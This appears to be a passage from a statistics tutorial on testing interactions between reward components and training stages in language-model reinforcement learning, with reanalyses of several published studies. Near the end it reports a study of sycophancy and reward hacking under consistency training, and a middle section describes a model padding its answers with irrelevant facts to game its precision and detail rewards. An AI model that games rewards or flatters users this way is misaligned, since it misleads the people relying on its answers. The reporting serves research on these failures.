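The choice of test matters more when cells have unequal numbers of runs. Hahn, Konietschke and Salmaso (2013), in *A comparison of efficient permutation tests for unbalanced ANOVA*, simulated 2×2 experiments with as few as five observations in a cell and compared five tests at the 5% level. Only the ANOVA-type statistic never exceeded the 5% error rate. In a 2×2 design, this statistic is the square of the unequal-variance t, with the same degrees of freedom. When the smallest cells were also the noisiest, the other tests gave too many false positives, up to 8% with symmetric errors and 10% with skewed ones. It is therefore reasonable to give a noisy cell extra runs, but losing runs from a noisy cell to crashes can raise the false positive rate of these other tests.

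The ANOVA-type test was somewhat too conservative in small samples, especially with skewed scores. The Wald-type test uses the same statistic but treats the variances as known, which lowers the p-value on the example data from 0.13 to 0.10. Hahn and colleagues found that the Wald-type test rejected true null hypotheses too often in small samples.

### When the cells share seeds

Suppose the same 16 scores had come from only four seeds, each used once in every cell:

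| Seed | M00 | M10 | M01 | M11 | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58 | 62 | 62 | 68 | 2 |
| 2 | 59 | 63 | 61 | 69 | 4 |
| 3 | 61 | 65 | 64 | 72 | 4 |
| 4 | 62 | 66 | 65 | 71 | 2 |

The null hypothesis is now that the mean of the four contrasts is zero. The observed mean is still 3, but the standard error falls to 0.58 because the variation shared by runs with the same seed cancels out. This gives t = 5.2 on 3 degrees of freedom, with p = 0.014 and a 95% confidence interval from 1.2 to 4.8.

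This analysis is valid only if the runs shared seeds. Sorting the scores in each cell and matching them by rank would make all four contrasts exactly 3, but the lack of variation would be an artefact of the sorting.

### Permutation tests

A permutation test replaces the theoretical t distribution with one built from the data. It shuffles the scores in a way that wouldn't change their joint distribution if the null hypothesis were true, recalculates the statistic, and repeats this many times. The p-value is the share of shuffles that give a statistic at least as extreme as the one from the original data.

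The obvious permutation test, which randomly reassigns all 16 scores to the four cells, is valid for an interaction only if neither reward has any effect. Here both rewards clearly help, so shuffling turns their main effects into noise. The shuffled contrasts have a standard deviation of 4.1 points, more than twice the real standard error, and the observed contrast of 3 gets a p-value of about 0.5. *Interaction Testing*, which compares several such methods by simulation, warns that tests based on shuffling outcomes may not be even approximately valid for interactions.

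According to *Permutation Tests for Multi-Factorial Analysis of Variance* (Anderson and ter Braak, 2003), an interaction's F has no exact permutation test, except in special cases, because shuffles that hold the main effects fixed cannot change the interaction contrast. Such shuffles are restricted to runs with the same setting of A and the same setting of B, and those runs are all in one cell.

The usual solution is to remove the main effects before shuffling. The additive model that best fits the 16 runs predicts 59.25, 64.75, 63.75 and 69.25 for M00, M10, M01 and M11. Subtracting these predictions leaves residuals, which contain the noise and any interaction. The test shuffles the residuals, adds the predictions back and recalculates the contrast. There are 12,870 ways to divide the residuals between the two cells the contrast adds and the two it subtracts, and 1,472 of them give a contrast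 of at least 3 in either direction. This gives a p-value of 0.11, close to the 0.13 from the t-test. The method is approximate because the main effects are estimates, but in Anderson and ter Braak's simulations it generally had more power than the alternatives.

Another way is to swap runs so that the main effects cancel. Hahn and colleagues describe synchronized tests, in which every run that moves between M00 and M10 is matched by one that moves between M01 and M11. If the rewards do not interact, the swaps reduce the apparent effect of A equally with B off and with B on, so the difference between those two effects does not change. The effect of B does not change either, because every run keeps its B setting.

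When the cells share seeds, the test can flip the signs of the per-seed contrasts instead. If the rewards don't interact and these contrasts are distributed symmetrically, a contrast of +4 is as likely as −4. *Permutation inference for the general linear model* (Winkler, Ridgway and colleagues, 2014) presents a general framework for both symmetric errors and exchangeable ones, meaning errors whose joint distribution doesn't change when they are reordered. Four seeds allow only 16 patterns of signs, so a two-sided p-value can't fall below 2/16 = 0.125, however consistent the contrasts are. A p-value below 0.05 requires at least six seeds.

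Permutation tests do not need normally distributed errors, but Anderson and ter Braak stress that they still assume equal variances. In *Analysis of MultiFactor Experimental Designs*, Good (2009) simulated experiments with several factors and found the ordinary analysis of variance remarkably robust to non-normal data and usually more powerful than permutation tests that shuffle all the labels, except in designs where one factor has only two levels. For a 2×2 experiment with a handful of runs per cell, the unequal-variance t-test is a sensible default, and a residual permutation test is a useful check.

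### The bootstrap

The bootstrap estimates uncertainty in the contrast by resampling the runs. It draws four runs from each cell with replacement, so some runs may appear more than once and others not at all. It then calculates the contrast and repeats the process thousands of times. The middle 95% of the results form a 95% confidence interval.

With few seeds, the bootstrap interval is too narrow. Resampling treats a cell's four observed scores as the whole population, so the variance within the cell is 10/4 = 2.5 instead of 10/3. Unlike the t distribution, the bootstrap also doesn't account for the error in estimating the spread from only four runs. On the example data, the bootstrap interval is about 0 to 6, compared with −1 to 7 from the t-test. A researcher could easily present the bootstrap result as borderline evidence of super-additivity.

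Bootstrap resampling can only reuse outcomes that occurred in the observed runs. If one run in ten collapses but none of the four observed runs did, the interval does not reflect the risk of collapse. The interval is also too narrow when there are few seeds, but this improves as seeds are added, and with ten per cell the variance is only 10% too small. A parametric bootstrap simulates new scores from a fitted additive model, so it is not limited to the observed values, but it requires assuming a shape for the error distribution.

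### Thousands of prompts are not thousands of runs

The regression's observations are the 16 model scores, each an average over many test prompts. Suppose there were 5,000 prompts, with one answer from each model. Treating the 80,000 answers as separate observations would leave the contrast at 3 points but wrongly reduce its standard error from 1.83 to 0.68, giving a p-value of about 0.00001. With 20,000 prompts, the standard error would halve again, even though no more models had been trained.

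That calculation shows only that these 16 models differ. The same random variation in a model's training affects all 5,000 of its answers, so they are not independent evidence about the reward.

In a permutation test, the unit to shuffle is the training run. Anderson and ter Braak give the example of a treatment with two levels and two groups of observations at each level. There are six ways to reassign the groups, but they produce only three distinct values of the test statistic. If the groups are training runs, two with a reward and two without, the p-value can never be lower than 1/3, no matter how many prompts are used to evaluate each run.

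The simplest remedy is to average each run's answers into one score and analyse the 16 scores, as above. A mixed model keeps the individual answers and gives each source of variation its own term:

answer score = b0 + b1·A + b2·B + b3·A·B + run + prompt + (prompt's own deviation from b3) + noise

The run term is the luck of one training run, shared by all its answers. The prompt term is the difficulty of one prompt, shared by all models. Statisticians call these effects crossed because every run answers every prompt. The third extra term allows the interaction to be stronger on some prompts than on others. If the interaction varies across prompts with standard deviation τ, and there are Q prompts, then

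standard error² = 4σ²/n + τ²/Q

If the interaction varies across prompts with a standard deviation τ of 40 points, the standard error rises from 1.83 to only 1.91 with 5,000 prompts, but to 2.56 with 500. If the interaction were the same for every prompt, the model would give the same answer as the 16 averages.

Mixed models don't make up for a lack of runs. Some software tests b3 as if the variances were known, which is too lenient with only 16 runs, so the analysis needs a small-sample correction. For answers marked right or wrong, b3 in the usual mixed model measures the interaction in log-odds instead of percentage points.

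Singh and colleagues checked their main comparisons with a crossed bootstrap, which resamples both the seeds and the test problems. Like the mixed model, it accounts for both sources of uncertainty, but any bootstrap is less reliable when there are few seeds.

### A worked case with ten seeds per cell

In *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory*, Malegaonkar, Patil and Christensen (2026) tested interactions with ten seeds per cell. They trained small agents in game-like environments, not language models. One factor was an exploration bonus, an extra reward for reaching situations the agent had not yet seen in the current episode. The other was the type of memory in the agent's neural network. They tried two bonuses, E3B and NovelD.

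In MysteryPath, the agent has to find an invisible path by trial and error and remember it. In MemoryS13, it has to look at an object and later choose the matching one. In TinyReproduce, it watches ten symbols and repeats them in reverse, so there is nothing to explore. Each seed contributed one number to the analysis, its average success rate over the last fifth of training, which avoids counting evaluation episodes as replicates. The interaction between five types of memory and the presence of a bonus came out as follows:

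| Environment | E3B: F | Permutation p | NovelD: F | Permutation p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MysteryPath | 226.4 | 0.0002 | 234.7 | 0.0002 |
| MemoryS13 | 22.1 | 0.00005 | 8.0 | 0.021 |
| TinyReproduce, paid at the end | 0.35 | 0.61 | 1.7 | 0.23 |
| TinyReproduce, paid per symbol | 0.73 | 0.58 | 1.2 | 0.29 |

Malegaonkar and colleagues give two reasons for pairing each F statistic with a permutation p-value. First, the cells had very different variances. Second, success rates are bounded and sometimes fell into two clusters, because some seeds learned the task and others stayed at chance. Permutation handles bounded, clustered data well, but it helps less with unequal variances because it also assumes equal variances.

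Their permutation test also has a weakness, because they shuffled the bonus labels within each type of memory. This keeps the differences between memory types but scrambles the main effect of the bonus along with the interaction. That may explain why the permutation p-value for NovelD in MemoryS13 was 0.021, when an F of 8.0 with these degrees of freedom would ordinarily have a p-value below 0.0001. Shuffling residuals would have kept the main effect out of the comparison.

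The published means and standard deviations allow an unequal-variance test of any 2×2 comparison in the table. In MemoryS13, the E3B bonus raised mean success from 50% to 92% for agents with a GRU, an older type of memory (standard deviations across seeds of 1 and 9 points). For agents with the newer Mamba-2, mean success fell from 86% to 76% (standard deviations of 14 and 23 points). The bonus's effect was therefore 52 points larger with the GRU (standard error 9 points, 18 degrees of freedom, 95% interval 33 to 71). When scores cluster, counting the seeds that learned the task is also useful. With the bonus, that count rose from zero to ten out of ten for the GRU and fell from nine to seven for Mamba-2.

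The study also contains an interaction between two rewards. In MysteryPath, the researchers compared paying the agent only for success with paying it for each step of progress along the path. Averaged over the five types of memory, the success rates were:

| | No bonus | E3B bonus | Effect of bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid for success only | 16.2% | 37.6% | +21.4 |
| Paid for progress | 48.6% | 38.6% | −10.0 |

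The contrast is −31.4 points with a standard error of about 1. The bonus compensated for an uninformative reward but interfered with an informative one. Malegaonkar and colleagues attribute the harm to E3B rewarding novelty at every step, which competes with the rewards for progress. NovelD gives its bonus less often, and it slightly raised the average success of agents rewarded for progress.

### One-sided tests and claims of additivity

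Super-additivity is a directional claim, so a one-sided test is legitimate if the experimenter chose the direction before seeing the results and would treat a large negative contrast only as a failure to find super-additivity. Few people would want to ignore evidence that two rewards undermine each other. Choosing the direction after seeing the results doubles the false positive rate to 10%. For the 16 runs, a one-sided test halves the p-value to 0.06, which is still above 0.05.

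A high p-value does not show that effects are additive. The interval from −1 to 7 includes zero, but it also includes an interaction larger than either reward's main effect. To claim additivity, a researcher first chooses a margin within which an interaction would be too small to matter, say ±2 points, and then runs two one-sided tests, known together as an equivalence test. One tests the hypothesis that the contrast is −2 or lower, and the other tests the hypothesis that it is +2 or higher. The researcher must reject both hypotheses, which is the same as finding that the 90% interval lies entirely inside the margin.

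The 90% interval for the 16 runs is −0.3 to 6.3 points, so they support additivity only for a margin wider than 6.3 points, which would be too wide to be useful. At this noise level, showing additivity within ±2 points with 90% power would take about 37 runs per cell, even if the true contrast were zero.

Singh and colleagues fixed their equivalence margins before training, at ±2 points in most studies and ±1 in four. The interaction they measured between the problem filter and the learning-rate schedule had a 95% interval from −1.6 to +0.3, so it would count as additive with a margin of ±2 but not ±1. Because the choice of margin can change the conclusion, researchers need to choose it before they see the results. Malegaonkar and colleagues had no preset margin for TinyReproduce, but they relied on intervals and not only on high p-values. These intervals ruled out a change of more than about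 6% in the variance between types of memory.

### Many pairs and many metrics

Five rewards form ten pairs, and testing each pair on three metrics means 30 tests. If all the effects were additive and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one p-value below 0.05 would be 79%.

Holm's correction keeps the chance of any false positive at or below 5%, whether or not the tests are independent. It sorts the p-values of m tests from lowest to highest and compares the lowest with 0.05/m, the next with 0.05/(m − 1), and so on, stopping at the first failure. For example, suppose three pairs of reward components have p-values of 0.012, 0.030 and 0.040. The first passes because it is below 0.05/3 = 0.017. The second fails because it is above 0.05/2 = 0.025. The third also fails because the procedure has already stopped, even though 0.040 is below its threshold of 0.05.

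The correction raises an already high threshold for significance. With four runs per cell and the noise of the example, a single contrast must be at least 4.0 points to be significant, while the largest of 30 must exceed 7 points. Singh and colleagues limited this increase by naming a small family of primary comparisons in advance and correcting only those. They labelled the rest secondary or exploratory. For rewards, the primary family might be the one or two pairs we have reason to expect will interact, tested on the metric that matters most. The other results are still worth reporting as hypotheses for a new experiment.

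### One run per cell

With one run in each cell of a 2×2, the four scores determine the contrast and leave nothing from which to estimate the noise. Larger tables offer a partial way round this. Suppose an experimenter tries three weights for each reward and does nine runs:

| | B weight 0 | B weight 0.5 | B weight 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A weight 0 | 61.75 | 61.5 | 62.75 |
| A weight 0.5 | 62.5 | 66 | 66.5 |
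| A weight 1 | 64.75 | 67.5 | 71.75 |

A general interaction could take any pattern, so estimating it would use up all the information left after the row and column averages. In 1949 John Tukey proposed a test for only one pattern, in which the interaction in each cell is a constant k times the row's effect times the column's effect. Under this pattern, the interaction is largest where A and B both have large effects. Estimating k takes one degree of freedom, and the remaining variation is treated as noise.

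In this table, the row means differ from the overall mean of 65 by −3, 0 and +3 points, and the column means by −2, 0 and +2. The best-fitting k is 0.25, which adds 1.5 points in the corner where both weights are 1. The product pattern accounts for a sum of squares of 9. The remaining 2.25 has 3 degrees of freedom, so F = 9/0.75 = 12 and p = 0.04.

A table with a rows and b columns leaves (a − 1)(b − 1) − 1 degrees of freedom for the noise, which is 3 for a 3×3 table and 0 for a 2×2. In a 2×2 table with two non-zero main effects, any interaction fits the product pattern perfectly, so there is no residual variation to compare it with.

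Tukey's test can also miss interactions that don't follow the product pattern. In simulations reported in *Modification of Tukey's Additivity Test* (Šimeček and Šimečková, 2012), it did well when the interaction followed that pattern but failed completely when the columns' part in the interaction was unrelated to their main effects, even with a strong interaction and a table of 10 rows and 50 columns. A reward that matters only above some threshold weight could produce the second kind of interaction. Šimeček and Šimečková propose a modified test that detects these cases much better, but they recommend adding a permutation test or bootstrap when there are fewer than about 20 rows or columns. Tukey's test also assumes that the leftover variation is noise, but in training some of it may be a real interaction of another shape. With nine runs, it is usually better to run each cell of a 2×2 design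 twice, which leaves one run over.

### Dropping an interaction that is not significant

After a result like p = 0.13, many researchers remove the product term, refit the regression and report only main effects. For the 16 runs, the refitted model gives an effect of 5.5 points for A, with a standard error of 0.97, while the full model gives 4.0 for A with B off, with a standard error of 1.29. The 5.5 is the average of A's effects with B off and B on. As an estimate of what A does by itself, it is biased by half the true interaction contrast.

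The significance test does little to prevent this. If the true contrast is 3 points and the noise is as in the example, a test with four runs per cell detects the interaction only about a third of the time. Otherwise, the researcher drops a real interaction, and the nominal 95% interval for A's solo effect then contains the true value only about 70% of the time.

*Factorial Designs, Model Selection, and (Incorrect) Inference in Randomized Experiments* (Muralidharan, Romero and Wüthrich, 2025) examined how often this matters in economics. Of 27 factorial experiments in the five leading journals between 2007 and 2017, 19 used the short model, which leaves the interactions out. When Muralidharan and colleagues put them back in, more than half of those experiments' results lost statistical significance. Those results depended on an assumption of additivity, but they were not necessarily wrong,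 because the full model has larger standard errors and some results would lose significance even if there were no interactions.

One argument for the short model is its greater statistical power. If interactions are negligible, every run helps estimate the effect of every reward, and the full model requires twice as many runs to estimate A's solo effect with the same precision. Muralidharan and colleagues accept this, but they also describe newer methods that recover some of the power without assuming that the interactions are zero. The short model also correctly estimates A's main effect in a balanced experiment, which is its average effect across runs with and without B. A developer who doesn't yet know whether B will be in the final recipe might reasonably want that average.

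The short model is defensible if the researcher chose it before training and either wants the average effect or has good reason to expect additivity. A non-significant interaction in a small experiment is not a good reason to expect it. For these 16 runs, it is safer to report that A adds 4 points with B off (95% interval 1.2 to 6.8) and 7 points with B on (4.2 to 9.8), and that the difference between these effects could be anywhere from −1 to 7 points.

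## What studies of combined rewards have found

Many studies of combined rewards test too few combinations to calculate an interaction contrast. *Knowing What to Solve Before How* (2026), on mathematical reasoning, started with a reward for correct answers and added others one after another. Scores rose with each addition, and the paper concludes that the rewards are "complementary rather than redundant". On Qwen3-4B, the first two additions each raised the score on AIME25, a 30-question competition test, by 6.7 points, or two questions. No run used the second added reward without the first, so the second gain may include an interaction between the two.

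Expense is one reason studies don't test every combination of rewards, but it can sometimes be reduced. Shao and colleagues, who could not afford a full factorial, found that their formatting reward reached its maximum early in training and gave little signal afterwards. Keeping such a reward on in every run would halve the number of cells.

Studies that test every combination of rewards often use the results only to pick the best one. *MENLO* (2025) trained models to judge how native-like a text sounds in 47 languages. The researchers started with an all-or-nothing reward and tested two additions, separately and together: partial credit for near misses and a bonus based on preferences between responses. With both additions, Qwen3-4B gained 2.3 points on one measure of accuracy (Macro-F1) and 1.7 on another, the best results of the four setups. The additions are super-additive on a given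 measure only if their separate gains sum to less than the combined gain.

Each experiment below allows at least one contrast, but most report a single training run per cell. With one run per cell, a contrast differs significantly from zero only if its size is more than about four times σ, the standard deviation between runs. Since σ is often 1 to 4 points, single-run contrasts of 3 or 4 points are weak evidence.

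### Precision, detail and relevance

In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with three rewards to make fewer false claims in long answers. The precision reward is the share of an answer's factual claims that a checking system can support with web searches. The detail reward grows with the logarithm of the number of supported claims. An answer receives the relevance reward when a judge model prefers it to one from the original model.

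The relevance reward is there because a model can earn the other two rewards without answering the question. When asked who Leon Wildes was, one early model said he was an immigration attorney and then listed many correct facts about immigration law.

With the precision reward always on, four of the runs form a complete 2×2. The scores are averages over six benchmarks:

| Added to the precision reward | Claims supported, % | Supported claims per answer | Unsupported claims per answer | Win rate against the original model, % |
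|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 69.7 | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5 |
| detail (weight 0.01) | 74.5 | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9 |
| relevance (weight 0.1) | 68.1 | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4 |
| both | 67.1 | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8 |
| Contrast | −5.8 | −4.5 | +1.6 | +4.0 |

With the precision reward alone, precision was 24.7 points above the original model's 45.0%, but supervised fine-tuning had already raised it to 55.9% before the reinforcement learning. The win rate of 43.5% means a judge usually preferred the original model's answers.

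The detail and relevance rewards are sub-additive for precision and super-additive for the win rate, and the same mechanism could explain both. Without the relevance reward, adding the detail reward raised precision by 4.8 points and lowered the win rate by 6.6. Chen and colleagues examined the answers and found that the model was padding them with true general statements that had little to do with the question. The padding raised precision and the number of supported claims but made the answers worse. With the relevance reward on, padding earned less reward, and adding the detail reward lowered precision by 1 point and the win rate by only 2.6. The negative contrast for precision therefore arises partly because the relevance reward prevented an inflated score, and it is not a reason to separate the two rewards.

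The training algorithm can't have created this interaction by rescaling the rewards, because this version of GRPO subtracts the group mean without dividing by the standard deviation. Chance is harder to rule out. The precision contrast would be significant if σ were below 1.5 points, and the win-rate contrast if σ were below 1.0. The win rate also varies with the choice of questions. Five of the six benchmarks have between 141 and 532 questions, so if each comparison is an independent win or loss, the average win rate has a standard error of at least 1.25 points. The win-rate contrast would then have a standard error of about 2.5 points, before counting any variation between training runs. Using the same questions for every model reduces this error somewhat, but the contrast of +4.0 is still only suggestive.

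A fifth run raised the detail weight to 0.1 with the relevance reward on. The model then made 44.2 supported claims per answer, but its win rate fell to 45.7%. No run used that detail weight without the relevance reward, so the interaction at the higher weight is unknown. Every run included the precision reward, so four of the eight combinations are missing, and we can't estimate how precision interacts with the other two rewards.

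### Rubrics, overall scores and code checks

Weng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training*, combined three ways of scoring a response. A rubric is a list of criteria written for the particular prompt, and a judge model checks them one at a time. A global score is the judge's overall mark out of 10. Code checks are small programs that test explicit requirements such as length or forbidden words.

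They first used these signals to pick the better response on RewardBench v2, a test of scoring methods, with Qwen3.5-35B-A3B as the judge:

| Signals | Without code, % | With code, % | Effect of code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global | 80.0 | 80.7 | +0.7 |
| Rubric | 77.0 | 77.8 | +0.8 |
| Rubric and global | 84.7 | 85.1 | +0.4 |

With the global score included in the reward, the interaction contrast between code and rubric is 85.1 − 84.7 − 80.7 + 80.0 = −0.3 points. It is small because the overall score averages six categories, and the contrast is zero in five of them. In the sixth, which tests precise instructions, code adds 4.6 points without the rubric and 2.7 with it, a contrast of −1.9. With an older judge model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, the contrast in this category was −2.6.

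Some overlap is expected, since a rubric can also penalize a response for ignoring a length limit. The weighting may also contribute. Weng and colleagues weight the available scores equally in this test. If they did the same in the ablation, the code score had half the weight when combined with only the global score, and a third when the rubric score was added.

For rubric and global scoring, the table has no cell with neither signal. Without it, the contrast is

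84.7 − 77.0 − 80.0 + M(neither) = M(neither) − 72.3

The paper reasonably calls the two signals complementary, since together they beat the better one by 4.7 points. Super-additivity would require a scorer with neither signal to get more than 72.3% right. Such a scorer has no basis for choosing, and if it picked one of four responses at random, it would get 25% right and the contrast would be about −47 points. That would show little more than that each signal alone is enough to identify most of the better responses.

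These figures describe scoring, with no model trained on the scores. Weng and colleagues then used the signals as rewards, training DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B for about 800 steps with each version. IFEval tests whether a model follows explicit instructions, and WritingBench tests writing:

| Reward | IFEval | WritingBench |
|---|---|---|
| none (untrained) | 57.1 | 50.4 |
| Global | 64.6 | 53.2 |
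| Rubric | 64.7 | 57.9 |
| Rubric and global | 65.7 | 58.4 |
| Rubric, global and code | 69.2 | 59.3 |

The ranking from the scoring test partly held in training. Rubric and global scoring together still beat either alone, and adding code still helped, but the sizes of the gains changed a great deal. Adding the global score to the rubric added 7.7 points in the scoring test, but in training it added 1.0 on IFEval and 0.5 on WritingBench. One likely reason for the smaller gain is that the global score's weight fell steadily to zero over the 800 steps, so the combined run ended up training on the rubric alone. The gain from adding code rose from 0.4 points in the scoring test to 3.5 on IFEval.

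With the untrained model as the "neither" cell, the contrast for rubric and global scoring is −6.5 on IFEval and −2.3 on WritingBench. As in earlier examples, using the untrained model may make both contrasts too low. The two rewards would be additive on IFEval if training on an uninformative reward raised the model's score to 63.6. That seems unlikely, because training on an ordinary reward model left the score at 56.1, slightly below the untrained model's. On WritingBench, an uninformative reward would only have to raise the score to 52.7, and the ordinary reward model raised it to 58.7, so the case for sub-additivity is much weaker there.

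The paper reports standard deviations over three runs, but it also reports one for the untrained model, so they appear to come from repeated evaluations rather than repeated training. Only three of the four cells involve training, which makes the conditions for significance slightly easier to meet. Ignoring evaluation noise, the IFEval contrast would be significant if the standard deviation between training runs (σ) were below 1.9 points, and the WritingBench contrast would be significant if σ were below 0.7.

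### Mathematics, code and puzzles in all eight combinations

Li, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Can One Domain Help Others?*, trained Qwen2.5-7B on every combination of maths, code and logic puzzles. Each domain has its own problems and its own rule for scoring answers. Switching on a domain therefore adds training data along with a reward, and the rewards never score the same response. The results, averaged over the tests in each domain, were:

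| Trained on | Maths tests, % | Code tests, % | Puzzle tests, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 22.48 | 67.46 | 9.07 |
| Maths | 47.48 | 64.23 | 22.42 |
| Puzzles | 29.47 | 71.35 | 61.98 |
| Code | 19.17 | 73.95 | 22.55 |
| Maths and puzzles | 49.72 | 44.90 | 49.78 |
| Maths and code | 47.22 | 75.06 | 25.34 |
| Puzzles and code | 32.06 | 74.88 | 55.15 |
| All three | 49.75 | 73.63 | 49.73 |

All eight cells are there, so every term can be calculated. Each pairwise contrast below is measured with the third domain off:

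| Tests | Maths × puzzles | Maths × code | Puzzles × code | Three-way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | −4.8 | +3.1 | +5.9 | −5.6 |
| Code | −23.2 | +4.3 | −3.0 | +20.9 |
| Puzzles | −25.6 | −10.6 | −20.3 | +17.3 |

Li and colleagues conclude that puzzle and maths data "provide mutual support". Adding puzzle data to maths data raises the score on the maths tests from 47.48 to 49.72. But training on both gains 27.24 points over the untrained model, less than the 31.99 points obtained by adding the gains from training on each alone, so the pair is sub-additive even on the tests where it does best.

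The code row averages two tests, HumanEval and MBPP, and its two largest numbers come from a single HumanEval score. The model trained on maths and puzzles scored 25.0% on HumanEval, while the other seven models scored between 66% and 84%. On MBPP, the contrast between maths and puzzles is +3.6. If the model's HumanEval score had matched the additive prediction of 75.0%, the code row would show +1.8 for maths and puzzles instead of −23.2, and −4.2 for the three-way term instead of +20.9. During that model's training run, its HumanEval score rose slightly and then fell sharply, so an earlier checkpoint would have given a very different interaction.

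The puzzle row's baseline is a problem because the untrained model solved only 0.27% of the puzzles on ZebraLogicBench, one of the row's two tests. Training on code alone raised this to 31.2%, and training on maths alone to 18.4%. Much of the increase probably comes from something any of the three domains can teach, such as giving an answer in the expected form.

With eight cells, the interaction between puzzles and code can be estimated without the untrained model, for example by using only the four runs that include maths. The contrast is 49.75 − 49.72 − 47.22 + 47.48 = +0.3 on the maths tests, −3.0 on the puzzle tests and −2.0 on MBPP. On HumanEval it is +37.8, again because of the one low score. These four runs also share their training settings, unlike the full set of eight, because Li and colleagues used the maths settings (longer responses, larger batches and more samples per problem)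 whenever maths was included.

The +0.3 contrast isn't good evidence of additivity either, because sampling error on AIME24 alone gives it a standard error of about 4 points. AIME24 has 30 questions and makes up a third of the maths average.

The same comparison can be made for maths and puzzles, using four runs that all include code. The contrast is −10.4 on the maths tests, −2.4 on the code tests and −8.2 on the puzzle tests. None of these figures depends on the untrained baseline or the odd HumanEval score. The maths and puzzle figures would be significant if σ were below 2.6 and 2.1 points respectively. This is the study's most convincing evidence that two domains overlap, although switching on maths also changes the training settings.

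### Five domains, trained jointly or merged

*To Mix or To Merge* (2026) covers more domains with fewer combinations. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-4B-Base on examples, then trained one copy on each of five domains (maths, coding, science, instruction following and tool use) and another on all five. With no pairs, the design gives only the sum of all the interactions. The sum is still informative, because it differs so much between tests:

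| Test | Before reinforcement learning | Sum of the five separate gains | Joint gain | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME24 (maths) | 56.04 | 49.17 | 25.16 | −24.01 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 42.68 | 41.15 | 10.94 | −30.21 |
| LiveCodeBench v5 (coding) | 55.92 | 26.40 | 7.29 | −19.11 |
| IFEval (instruction following) | 79.48 | 13.13 | 14.05 | +0.92 |
| BFCL v3 (tool use) | 50.05 | 9.96 | 10.69 | +0.73 |

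Training on any one of the other four domains changed the tool-use score by less than 1 point, so the separate gains had little overlap and the effects are close to additive. On GPQA-Diamond, training on each domain alone raised the score, from 3.4 points for tool use to 15.8 for maths, but the joint run gained less than maths training alone. The paper describes "synergistic effects" between the reasoning domains. Training on one does often improve another, but this transfer also makes the separate gains overlap.

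Some of the shortfall has other causes. The separate gains on AIME24 would add up to a score of 105%, so full additivity was impossible on that test. The sum also counts any general effect of reinforcement learning five times. If that effect were as large as the smallest of the five gains on each test, counting it only once would leave a shortfall of 17.8 points on AIME24 and 16.6 on GPQA-Diamond. Each single-domain run also had 400 steps, while the joint run had 1,000 for all five domains, or about half as many per domain. Longer joint training might have closed part of the gap.

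Developers can also train a separate model for each domain and combine them afterwards. The simplest way to merge them is to add up the changes that each training run made to the model's weights, scale the total, and apply it to the starting model. This method adds weight changes instead of scores. Comparing a merged model with a jointly trained one gives a rough idea of how much the domains gain or lose by influencing each other during training.

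The average difference between joint training and merging is small. In *To Mix or To Merge*, joint training averaged 61.2 over nine tests, and the best method of merging weights averaged 61.0. Distillation, which trains a new model to imitate the five specialist models, averaged 61.6. Joint training used 58.3% of the GPU hours needed to train the specialists and distil them.

Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Consolidating RLVR Capabilities Across Domains*, made the same comparison on two Qwen3 models, with similar domains. IFBench is another test of instruction following, and the averages cover eight tests:

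| | Average, 4B model | IFBench, 4B model | Average, 8B model | AIME25, 8B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist for each domain | 63.9 | 49.0 | 53.8 | 39.2 |
| Merged weights | 63.7 | 41.0 | 53.7 | 41.4 |
| Joint training | 62.3 | 39.8 | 54.6 | 45.7 |
| Distillation | 63.3 | 47.3 | 53.2 | 37.1 |

On average, the three methods score within 1.4 points of each other, and their ranking differs between the two models. On a single test, they can differ by as much as 8.6 points. Joint training scored 6.5 points higher than the maths specialist on AIME25 but 9.2 points lower than the instruction-following specialist on IFBench. Averaging over all the tests would hide both differences.

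Wu and colleagues also found that the weight changes from maths, science and coding point in similar directions, while those from instruction following and tool use are nearly at right angles to the rest. This fits the pattern in the five-domain table, where the reasoning gains overlapped and the other two were close to additive. The two studies divide the domains in the same way despite using different starting models and measurements, though this doesn't prove that the overlap in weights causes the overlap in scores.

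### Training in stages

So far, "both on" has meant training on both rewards at once. Developers also train on one and then the other, and the order can matter as much as the combination. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Domains Interact*, trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 5,000 problems from each of several domains:

| Training | Maths test, % | Science test, % |
|---|---|---|
| One domain only (the one tested) | 82.8 | 38.3 |
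| Maths, then science | 83.3 | 40.8 |
| Science, then maths | 77.8 | 25.4 |

Reversing the order of maths and science training changes only M11. The other three models are the same either way, so whatever they score, the interaction contrast is 5.5 points higher on the maths test and 15.4 points higher on the science test when maths comes first. A claim that two training stages are super-additive therefore has to include their order.

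Forgetting may explain why science suffered most when maths training followed it, but it can't explain why the model did poorly on logic immediately after training on it. When trained on science, then maths, then logic, the model scored only 63.8% on logic, compared with 88.1% after training on logic alone and 95.4% after training on a mixture of all three domains. The average score ranged from 56.3% to 70.0% across the six possible orders and was 71.9% for the mixture. Yang and colleagues say they have no deep explanation for these effects. They also don't report the spread between runs, though that spread would have to be unusually large for a 15-point gap to arise by chance.

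Whether a method is safe to use can also depend on how training stages interact. Consistency training teaches a model to respond similarly to related prompts or across repeated samples, usually by training it on its own outputs. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) fine-tuned open models to misbehave in specific ways and then applied seven kinds of consistency training. One misbehaviour was sycophancy, which here meant agreeing with a user's wrong answer to a maths problem.

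Africa and Mani compared the base versions of Llama 3.1, at 8 and 70 billion parameters, with the instruction-tuned versions. Consistency training raised sycophancy by an average of 19.8 percentage points in the base models and lowered it by 0.2 in the tuned ones. The interaction contrast, which is the difference between these two effects, is −20.0 points, so prior tuning almost removed this increase. Prior tuning made little difference for the other misbehaviours, including reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in a task's scoring.

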